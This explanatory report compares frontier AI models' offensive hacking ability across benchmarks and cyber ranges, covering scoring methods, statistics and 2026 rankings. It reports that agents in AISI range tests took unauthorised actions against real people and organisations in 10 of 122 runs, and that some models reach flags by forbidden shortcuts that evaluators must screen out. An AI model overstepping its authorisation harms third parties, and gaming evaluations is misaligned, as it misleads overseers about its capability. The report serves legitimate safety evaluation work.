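# Comparing the offensive cyber capability of frontier AI models

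## What does it mean to test an AI model's hacking ability?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them against the owner's wishes. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and independent researchers have tested this ability in large language models, the technology behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. They report how often a model succeeds at set tasks, and readers use the figures to rank different developers' models. A model family is a series of successive models from one developer, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Many of the strongest models are closed-weight, which means users can reach them only through the developer's service, and the developer can monitor and restrict their use. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

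### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems. Criminals and intelligence agencies do it without permission. Penetration testers use much the same methods under contract, so that the owner can repair the weaknesses they find. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI developers' industry body, calls such skills dual-use in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), because whoever can identify a vulnerability can either exploit it or patch it.

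Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two parts of an attack on software, vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness, for example by reading through a large body of code for a mistake such as a buffer overflow, where a program can write past the end of its allotted memory. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack by finding the exact inputs that make the program misbehave. The attack may only crash the program. The most severe result is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target.

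An intruder must both discover vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them, but a model can improve at one much faster than at the other. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the model a clear advance in exploit development but could not tell how large an advance it was in discovery. Companies with access to the model had recorded far more vulnerabilities than before, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits for the search, so heavier spending may account for much of the rise. The model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited library that other AI scanners had already searched.

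Exploit development is also easier to score than vulnerability discovery. A tester can give the model a description of a vulnerability, ask for an exploit and check automatically whether the exploit crashed the program or retrieved a secret file. Nobody has a complete list of the weaknesses in a real codebase, so a tester cannot easily measure what share of them a model found. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated test of discovery in source code, meaning one where the best models still score far enough below the maximum for the test to separate them. The fifteen or so benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that it collected mostly measure exploit development, so a ranking based on them mostly reflects that skill.

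A real intrusion takes more than one exploit. The attacker has to survey the network, get into one machine, gain higher privileges and move on to the next. Testers therefore use two broad formats. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle, which the model solves by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. A cyber range is a simulated network where an attack requires many linked steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, says that the attacker in its ranges starts with a foothold already in place.

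### What the score belongs to

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. AISI, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* discusses scaffolds, once spent two weeks on concentrated experiments to improve a single one. Testers' work to bring out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation.

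The tester also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, and the budget is a measure of how much computing the attempt may use. Models act differently from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat each task and report either the average success rate or pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports pass@16 on its internal cyber ranges, whereas AISI's capture-the-flag scores are averages over single attempts. The same model would score higher by OpenAI's measure because it would need to solve each task only once in 16 attempts.

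The last setting concerns safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the model. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that a developer runs around the model and can switch off for a chosen tester without changing the model. A model that refuses a task scores zero, just like a model that cannot do it, so testers who want to measure maximum capability first try to remove the refusals and filters.

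### One attempt, from instruction to score

The tester first builds a sandbox, an isolated set of machines that includes the target. The tester then gives the model an objective, such as finding a protected piece of data, and a scope and rules that limit how it may proceed. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next step. This can go on for hundreds of steps without human help. The attempt ends when the model submits the right flag, which a program checks against the hidden string, or runs out of budget. On a range, the tester can also give partial credit by counting how many steps of the attack the model completed.

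A correct flag doesn't prove that a model solved the task legitimately, because the model may have used a forbidden shortcut, such as looking up the solution online. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that the institute's staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. The attempts are averaged and plotted on a chart only after this check.

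The test settings behind such a point vary even within one publication. The settings below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers two sets of capture-the-flag tasks and a 32-step range called The Last Ones.

| Test | Models | Runs | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier capture-the-flag tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus | 10 | 2.5 million |
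| Easier capture-the-flag tasks | GPT-5 to Mythos Preview | 5 | 2.5 million |
| Harder capture-the-flag tasks | Models since August 2025 | 5 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 100 million |
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Sonnet 4.5 | 15, then 5 | 10 million, then 100 million |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.3-Codex | 10, then 5 | 10 million, then 100 million |
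| The Last Ones | Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | 10 million |

Mythos Preview completed the whole range in three of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. AISI notes that it explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access. The result therefore measures what the model can do when told to attack, and does not show whether it would attack anyone unprompted.

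Testing took about three years to reach this form. AISI started in 2023 by probing models through chat, and moved to capture-the-flag tasks as the models gained tools. In late 2023, according to AISI, the leading models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which suit a person with less than a year's experience. Two years later the best averaged 50%. Over roughly the same period, the leading models' time horizon rose from under ten minutes to more than an hour. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts on them, and became the first model to finish The Last Ones. By then, isolated puzzles had become much less useful for telling the best models apart, and simulated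 networks without defenders were becoming less useful too, so AISI announced that it would build ranges with active monitoring and incident response.

### Who runs the tests

AISI was founded in 2023 and had studied more than 30 leading systems by the end of 2025. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so its access depends on the developers' consent. As a trusted partner, it has much more access than a customer and can disable the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. For a long time it also let models use the open internet during range tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents with internet access took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, so range scores from before and after that month may reflect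 different conditions.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on its published cyber tests. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). ExecutiveGov reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards.

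Little of that work is public. In July 2026 the British and American institutes released the results of a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By August members of Congress were asking why the American center had stopped publishing its reports. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally, and critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings.

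The White House has its own testing programme. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported in August that the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking ability, but that an official would not immediately name the metrics or explain how results would be released. The benchmark used to decide whether a model counts as highly capable is classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot compare its results with those of other tests.

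Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. They have the fullest access to the models and the most obvious stake in the results. A high score attracts customers who want to defend their software, but it can also take a model past a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger protection. Outsiders may therefore suspect a developer of exaggerating or understating its results, and sceptics did accuse Anthropic of exaggerating about Mythos Preview. Each company also has its own way of eliciting a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are these same companies, concedes that the lack of standard methods makes results from different developers hard to compare.

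Contractors' tests allow some comparison between developers' models. Irregular, a security company, built CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attack scenarios, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published scores on it. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the scores were comparable between developers. XBOW, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview, published a comparison of six models on a private benchmark, but Epoch AI could not confirm any details beyond the published chart.

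Universities supply many of the public benchmarks. Researchers at Stanford built Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and a group at Berkeley built CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 past vulnerabilities. Anyone can inspect and repeat these tests, unlike the governments' private suites. However, solutions to public tasks can end up in the training data of later models. Academics also usually have the same access to closed models as ordinary customers, with the safeguards on.

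### Three questions a comparison may answer

People who ask which model is the better hacker may want to know different things, and the right test conditions depend on which.

To compare models under equal conditions, testers should give each one the same tasks, scaffold, budget, number of attempts and safeguard setting. NIST reports that the testers in the Kimi K3 assessment disabled system-level safeguards on the American closed-weight models, which kept the developers' filters from lowering those models' scores. Full equality is hard to achieve because a scaffold developed with one model family may suit another badly, and a million tokens cost more from some developers than from others.

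A government deciding how dangerous a model is will care more about what it can do at its best. Treating all models equally makes that harder to measure, so the tester should fit the scaffold to each model, raise the budget and remove whatever safeguards can be removed. Any result is still a lower bound, since somebody with more time or skill might get more out of the model. AISI acknowledges that its tests may underestimate the most a model can do. A gap between two models may therefore partly reflect how much effort testers put into each.

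What users can do with the public version of a model is another separate question, and answering it requires testing the finished product with its refusals and filters in place. AISI's range results do not come from such a test, and its incident report stresses that its settings differ from the public's. The distinction nearly disappears for open-weight models, because users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and run the model without going through the developer. A closed model can therefore outperform an open-weight one in a government laboratory and still be less useful to an ordinary attacker.

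Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing a model at three stages: before they add safeguards, after they add them, and again close to release. The last round matters because a model keeps changing during development. A version saved during that process is called a checkpoint, and two checkpoints of the same model can differ a good deal in skill. In spring 2026, some commentators said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview at hacking, while others said it was well behind. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to the use of two Mythos Preview checkpoints. An early one was very close to GPT-5.5, and the one Anthropic released in April was much stronger. Most customers could use neither, because Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software.

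## Which tests are used, and what counts as success in each?

A model that can reliably crash a program may be unable to take control of it, so a ranking depends on what the test counts as success. In capture-the-flag suites, the model succeeds by retrieving a flag. Exploit tests start from a real vulnerability and differ in how fully the model must exploit it. Cyber ranges measure how many steps the model completes in an attack on a whole network.

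### Capture-the-flag suites

AISI's 96 "narrow cyber tasks" cover vulnerability research, web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The institute sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would need. It uses a fixed subset of 70 for comparisons with older models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 18 of the 70 suit technical non-experts, such as a data analyst who knows little about security. Another 25 are at apprentice level (roughly one to three years' experience), 19 at practitioner level (three to ten years) and 8 at expert level (more than ten).

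These labels are approximate, since AISI earlier equated apprentice level with less than a year's experience. The expert tier is also small, so each expert task in the subset counts for 12.5 percentage points of the expert score.

AISI averages success over repeated attempts. It also assigns each task the time an expert would need and uses these times to calculate time horizons. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each task is self-contained, so the score does not show whether a model could combine several skills in one attack.

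*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions and rates the difficulty of each by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The model receives a description of the goal and some starter files, and works by typing commands into a Linux system. In tasks that involve attacking a server, the model's own copy of the files contains a dummy flag, so it must carry out the attack to get the real one.

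A correct flag scores one and anything else scores zero. In 2024 the models solved only tasks that had taken human teams 11 minutes or less, so most results were zeros. Zhang and colleagues therefore split each task into questions about its intermediate steps, such as which file contains the login details, and gave partial credit for the answers. The questions also guide the model towards the solution, and Epoch AI compares models using the scores obtained without them.

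CTF-Archive is a larger collection of the same kind. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI took 285 difficult challenges from a cybersecurity platform developed at Arizona State University, and it reports the share a model solves. Each task is worth about a third of a percentage point, compared with 2.5 points in Cybench, so one lucky success changes the score much less.

Every capture-the-flag task, whether the player is a human or an AI, has a flag to find. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each Cybench task to make sure that it was solvable. Someone attacking real software can't be sure that it contains a flaw they can exploit.

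### From a crash to control of the program

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,507 vulnerabilities that people have already found and fixed in 188 real open-source projects. The vulnerabilities come from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds large numbers of random inputs to programs to see which inputs break them. In the standard version of the test, the model gets the code from before the fix and a short description of the vulnerability, and must write an input that triggers it.

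To score an attempt, the testers run the unfixed and fixed versions of the program on the input the model produced. They build both versions with a sanitizer, a tool that makes a program crash when it misuses memory. The attempt succeeds if the unfixed version crashes and the fixed one does not. If both crash, the model has probably triggered a different fault.

CyberGym has four levels of difficulty. At level 0, the model gets only the code and must find a vulnerability itself. Level 1, which produces the usual CyberGym score, mainly measures how well a model can reproduce a known vulnerability. Level 2 adds a record of where in the code the crash occurs, and level 3 adds the fix, which simulates an attacker who studies a security update before everyone has installed it.

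Reproducing a vulnerability takes human experts about five hours. The best model in the 2025 paper reproduced 22% of them. The task ends when the program crashes, so the score does not show whether the model could have taken control of the program. The test also covers only memory errors, almost all in C and C++ programs.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where CyberGym stops, with an input that already triggers the vulnerability. The model must then achieve arbitrary code execution. The test covers 898 vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and 185 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model gets one attempt per vulnerability, normally lasting up to two hours.

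To succeed, the model must submit a flag that it can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the assigned vulnerability and not an easier way in. This check widens the gap between the models. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but only 157 of Mythos Preview's and 120 of GPT-5.5's counted as successes.

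Two authors checked the judges against their own verdicts on 58 attempts. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them on all 58 and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge counted an exploit of the wrong vulnerability as a success. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's attempts, so that model's total may be slightly too high. At that error rate, the excess would be a few successes, far too few to explain the model's lead of 37.

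The headline scores were measured on targets with standard defences switched off. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues repeated the successful attacks with the defences on, the models succeeded again in 69 of 369 cases.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers less software but leaves the defences enabled. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, all reported since 2024. For each one, the model gets a description and the fix, but no input that triggers the vulnerability. The model has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of time because some developers' services respond more slowly than others.

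The test awards up to 16 flags, which here mark abilities the model has demonstrated and are not hidden strings. They form a ladder with five tiers:

| Tier, from lowest to highest | Flags | What the model has demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Its input reaches the faulty code |
| Triggering | 3 | Its input makes the unfixed program misbehave, but not the fixed one |
| Control inside V8 | 4 | It can locate, read or change data inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain damage |
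| Control outside the sandbox | 5 | It can locate, read or change data elsewhere in the program's memory |
| Takeover | 2 | It can redirect the program and, at the top, run code of its own choosing |

Programs check every flag, without a human or AI judge. For the upper three tiers, these programs use secret values that change at random, so a model cannot pass by printing a memorised answer.

### What a ladder reveals

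Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench because it earned many of the lower flags. It would have scored zero if only arbitrary code execution counted. NIST reports that the model achieved this on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models averaged 20. Partial progress can matter in practice, since a skilled attacker could finish an exploit that a model has begun, as Wang, Schiller and colleagues point out.

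Counting only crashes hides differences among stronger models. In the main version of the test, Lee and Brumley found that Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the vulnerabilities and Mythos Preview triggered 37, but Opus 4.7 never escaped the sandbox, while Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18. Scoring each stage also shows where models tend to stall. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 could trigger some faults but not gain control inside V8, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gained that control but rarely or never escaped the sandbox.

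Two of the 16 flags on this ladder require only that the input reach the faulty code, which the model can locate from the fix. Almost every model gets both flags, so a score of 32% does not mean that a model is a third of the way to a working attack.

Testers also calculate ExploitBench scores in different ways, and two scores are comparable only if the testers used the same rule. Lee and Brumley count the vulnerabilities on which a model reached each tier in at least one of three attempts. CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that a model captured. Epoch AI averages over attempts and awards all 16 flags to any attempt that achieves code execution.

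Even "arbitrary code execution" means different things in different tests. ExploitGym accepts any method that makes the target run a protected program and reveal the flag. ExploitBench requires the model's own code to run in the part of V8 that a remote attacker would have to reach. Lee and Brumley argue that their ExploitBench rule is closer to a real attack on a browser, but admit that it rejects some exploits that work by other routes. An attacker who can run code in V8 is still inside the browser's outer sandbox.

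Newer tests cover a wider range of skills. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) presents *KEX-bench*, which checks for five intermediate abilities in the Windows and Linux kernels. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends CyberGym to cover discovering a vulnerability, proving that it exists and repairing it, using 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

### Attacks that take many steps

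In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute said that capture-the-flag tests are unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring a real intruder would face. AISI built its ranges to test whether models could sustain an attack across many machines.

The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, divided into four subnets, or separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The main score is the average number of steps completed within the token budget. AISI also reports how many attempts completed all 32 steps.

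The average can hide large differences between attempts. According to NIST, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Because the steps form a chain, a model that gets stuck on an early step is not tested on the later ones. AISI adds that the step count does not show whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

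Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the Cooling Tower range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the range in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so.

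Both ranges lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a real network, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alert. The Last Ones also has a route to the goal deliberately built in, so there is always a way to reach it.

CyScenarioBench includes some of what AISI's ranges leave out. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company studies real incidents and turns the attackers' decisions into attack trees, which map the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. It then builds new environments around these trees. The environments include monitoring tools, which react to the model's actions, and simulated employees, who may fall for a deception. In some scenarios the model must extract login details from a recording of a meeting.

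Irregular tests models at three levels: a single task, a sequence along one branch of the tree, and a full campaign with several possible routes. The scores Epoch AI collected are the share of runs in which the model completed everything. Partial progress does not count towards these scores, although Irregular also records how models fail, for example by choosing the wrong branch or losing track of the state of the network. The company acknowledges that its simulations are still artificial and that it can only roughly measure how errors build up. It also does not yet fully test several models working together.

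| Test | What the model faces | What counts as success | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI narrow tasks | 96 puzzles in four tiers | Correct flag | Combining skills in a longer attack |
| Cybench | 40 competition puzzles | Correct flag | Combining skills; partial progress in the usual score |
| CTF-Archive | 285 difficult puzzles | Correct flag | Combining skills; partial progress |
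| CyberGym | 1,507 known vulnerabilities | A crash that the fix prevents | Everything after the crash |
| ExploitGym | 898 known vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it | Code execution through the assigned vulnerability | Partial progress; standard defences in the headline score |
| ExploitBench | 41 known V8 vulnerabilities, each with its fix | Up to 16 flags, ending in code execution | Other software; escape from the browser's outer sandbox |
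| The Last Ones | Corporate network with about 20 machines | Steps completed, out of 32 | Defenders; penalties for alerts |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Steps completed, out of 7 | Defenders; penalties for alerts |
| CyScenarioBench | Private scenarios modelled on real incidents | Complete scenario | Partial progress |

### When a test stops separating the models

Models quickly saturate tests of hacking ability. In 2024, most models failed most Cybench tasks. By June 2026, Epoch AI considered the test essentially saturated, and a month later CAISI listed it among its "historical benchmarks". On CyberGym, the best published score rose from 22% in 2025 to 74% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By June, Epoch AI suspected that CyberGym was also essentially saturated.

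In spring 2026, AISI's narrow tasks became too easy to measure the full capability of frontier models. The suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and none longer than 12 hours. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. Both had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which is low for such tasks. Without that limit, the success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that it can still compare models over time, but the results therefore measure what a model can do with relatively few tokens.

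The Last Ones still separates the leading models from weaker ones, but it is becoming easier for models to finish. By August 2026, four months after Mythos Preview first finished it, NIST had reported that four publicly released closed-weight models had done so. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

A test can be saturated below 100% because some of its tasks may be impossible or unclear. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the vulnerability, so it treats 95% as the maximum. It suspects the real maximum is lower because the instructions don't make clear that only the described vulnerability counts. Anthropic reports that leading models can crash the programs more than 95% of the time if any crash counts. Many of the remaining failures may therefore come from misunderstanding the task rather than from a lack of skill.

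The effect is larger in ExploitGym, which includes vulnerabilities that may be impossible to turn into code execution. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% are exploitable with the defences off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17%. If 65% of the tasks are achievable, it succeeded on 27% of those (157 of roughly 584).

Unequal models can look the same on a test if they all score near its maximum. According to Epoch AI, scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the released version of Mythos Preview. ExploitBench and ExploitGym were harder and showed a clear gap between the two models.

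Some testers had given up on the public tests earlier. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin said that by late 2025 his company considered the tests "totally saturated". Armadin's agents had extra training and human expertise, so an unmodified model might not have done as well. In June 2026 Irregular released a newer test that includes gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network.

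### Public tests and private ones

Epoch AI could find the vague descriptions in CyberGym because the tasks are public. Outsiders cannot check AISI's or Irregular's private tasks for such faults. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues complained that other researchers could not easily run AISI's and OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, and offered Cybench as an open alternative.

Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions because models can learn public solutions during training. Nearly half the tasks appeared after December 2023, when the training data of all but one of the models they tested ended. Models trained since then may have seen the solutions.

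Wang, Shi and colleagues tested for training-data contamination by adding 139 more recent vulnerabilities to CyberGym, and found no strong effect on 2025 models. ExploitGym has some protection because complete solutions to many of its tasks have never been published, and its judge rejects attempts that only reproduce a known public exploit. ExploitBench is more exposed because Lee and Brumley have released its code and the full transcripts of the public models' attempts. This lets others check the results, but future models could also learn from the released material.

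Irregular avoids this risk by building new environments and keeping them secret, so readers must rely on the company's account of how realistic and fair its scenarios are. The British and American institutes used both kinds of test on Kimi K3. Other researchers can rerun one of them, ExploitBench, but not the other, The Last Ones.

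## How do the leading closed models compare on the same tests?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest in the main government comparisons of spring and summer 2026. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on capture-the-flag tasks, and Mythos Preview did better at developing exploits. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a simulated network with much stronger defences, but AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on that network.

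### Spring 2026: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, the model completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expected it to get further with a higher limit.

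AISI then tested GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average success rates of four models on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks:

| Model | Developer | Success on expert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

The top two models are only about three percentage points apart. All four percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 105 (75, 72, 55 and 51), which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If so, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by three successful attempts. AISI's figure for Mythos Preview changed by more than this from one publication to the next, from 73% in April to 68.6% in the comparison with GPT-5.5. New attempts or a slightly different set of tasks could cause a change of that size.

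GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 19 points, and Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.7 by 20. These gaps within each family are about seven times the gap between the two leaders, so a statement such as "Claude is better than GPT at hacking" means little unless it names the models.

AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one model family. It also said hacking ability might be a by-product of general improvements in reasoning, coding and autonomy, in which case further increases could follow quickly. The scores are consistent with that explanation but cannot confirm it, because they don't show which part of a model's training produced the ability.

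Release dates also affect a ranking when models improve this fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the leading models' time horizon on cyber tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model released two months after its rival would have a time horizon about a third longer, even if the two developers were progressing equally fast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend.

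### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview completed the full range, The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts. GPT-5.5, the second model to finish it, did so in two of ten. A difference of one success could easily be luck.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain each figure is. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for success rates because it works reasonably well with few attempts. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are:

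(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For GPT-5.5, *p* is 0.2 and *n* is 10. The part before the ± sign is 0.2 + 0.192 = 0.392, and the part after it is 1.96 × 0.160 = 0.314. Dividing both by 1.384 gives 0.283 ± 0.227, so GPT-5.5's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The same calculation for Mythos Preview gives about 11% to 60%. The two ranges mostly overlap.

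Overlapping intervals mean that the test was too small to show whether the models differ. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, their number of successes in ten attempts each would still differ by at least one about 79% of the time. AISI would need roughly 290 attempts per model to distinguish reliably between true rates of 20% and 30%, which would take up to 29 billion tokens per model at the limit it used.

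In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 was now at three of ten. The intervals, 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%, still overlap considerably. However, the newer checkpoint also completed the Cooling Tower range, which GPT-5.5 had not. Part of Mythos Preview's lead on the two ranges in May came from the change in checkpoint.

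A confidence interval covers only the random variation between attempts at the same test. More attempts at The Last Ones would better estimate how often a model completes that range, but could not show whether the models would rank in the same order on a different range, and AISI had only two at the time.

### July 2026: the order depends on the test

In July, CAISI published results for three closed models alongside its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. It tested the models on ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, and on capture-the-flag tasks from CTF-Archive, listed in its results table as CTF-Archive Diamond. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which measure how much a score would typically vary by chance.

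| Model | ExploitBench: share of flags captured | CTF-Archive Diamond: share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |

Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench but trailed it by 4.9 points on CTF-Archive, so which model ranks higher depends on the test.

The evidence that Mythos Preview leads in exploit development is much stronger than the evidence that GPT-5.5 leads on the puzzles. The ExploitBench standard errors are probably too small, because they match the usual formula with every flag in three attempts at each vulnerability treated as an independent trial. The flags are successive steps, so a model that gets stuck early misses several at once. But other testers found the same order, both on ExploitGym and in Lee and Brumley's own ExploitBench runs.

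The CTF-Archive percentages correspond to 201 solved tasks for GPT-5.5 and 187 for Mythos Preview. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 3 percentage points in Mythos Preview's favour to 13 in GPT-5.5's. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would probably narrow that range. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher on AISI's separate set of expert tasks, which strengthens the evidence that it is better at these puzzles, but the two models could still be about equal.

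Exploiting a browser engine takes many dependent steps within one large program, while a capture-the-flag suite covers many kinds of problems. Mythos Preview may be better at long, deep tasks without being better at all security skills. Special familiarity with browsers is a less likely explanation, since ExploitGym also includes ordinary programs and the Linux kernel.

The ranking also changes if it includes only publicly available models, which excludes Mythos Preview because Anthropic had restricted access to it. Of the two public models, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 on both tests, by 2.6 points on ExploitBench and 22.1 on CTF-Archive. CAISI tested all three models with system-level safeguards disabled, so these scores do not measure what a customer could achieve with either public model.

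Google's models are missing from both governments' comparisons. CAISI's table has no Gemini model, and AISI's April results for The Last Ones cover only Anthropic and OpenAI models. Lee and Brumley tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on ExploitBench under the same conditions as the other models, and it stalled at about the same stage as GPT-5.5.

### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

Irregular tested OpenAI's next two models on CyScenarioBench, its test of complete attacks, and on the Atomic Challenges and FrontierCyber. The Atomic Challenges are short tasks with one objective each, in three areas of security. FrontierCyber gives the model a verifiable objective on current, real software and hardware, with no vulnerability planted for it to find.

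Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* judged GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. The next model brought a much larger change, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol again for that second comparison, so it has two sets of scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | GPT-5.6 Sol, second report | GPT-6 Astra |
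|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | Not given | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | Not given | 19 of 197 | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

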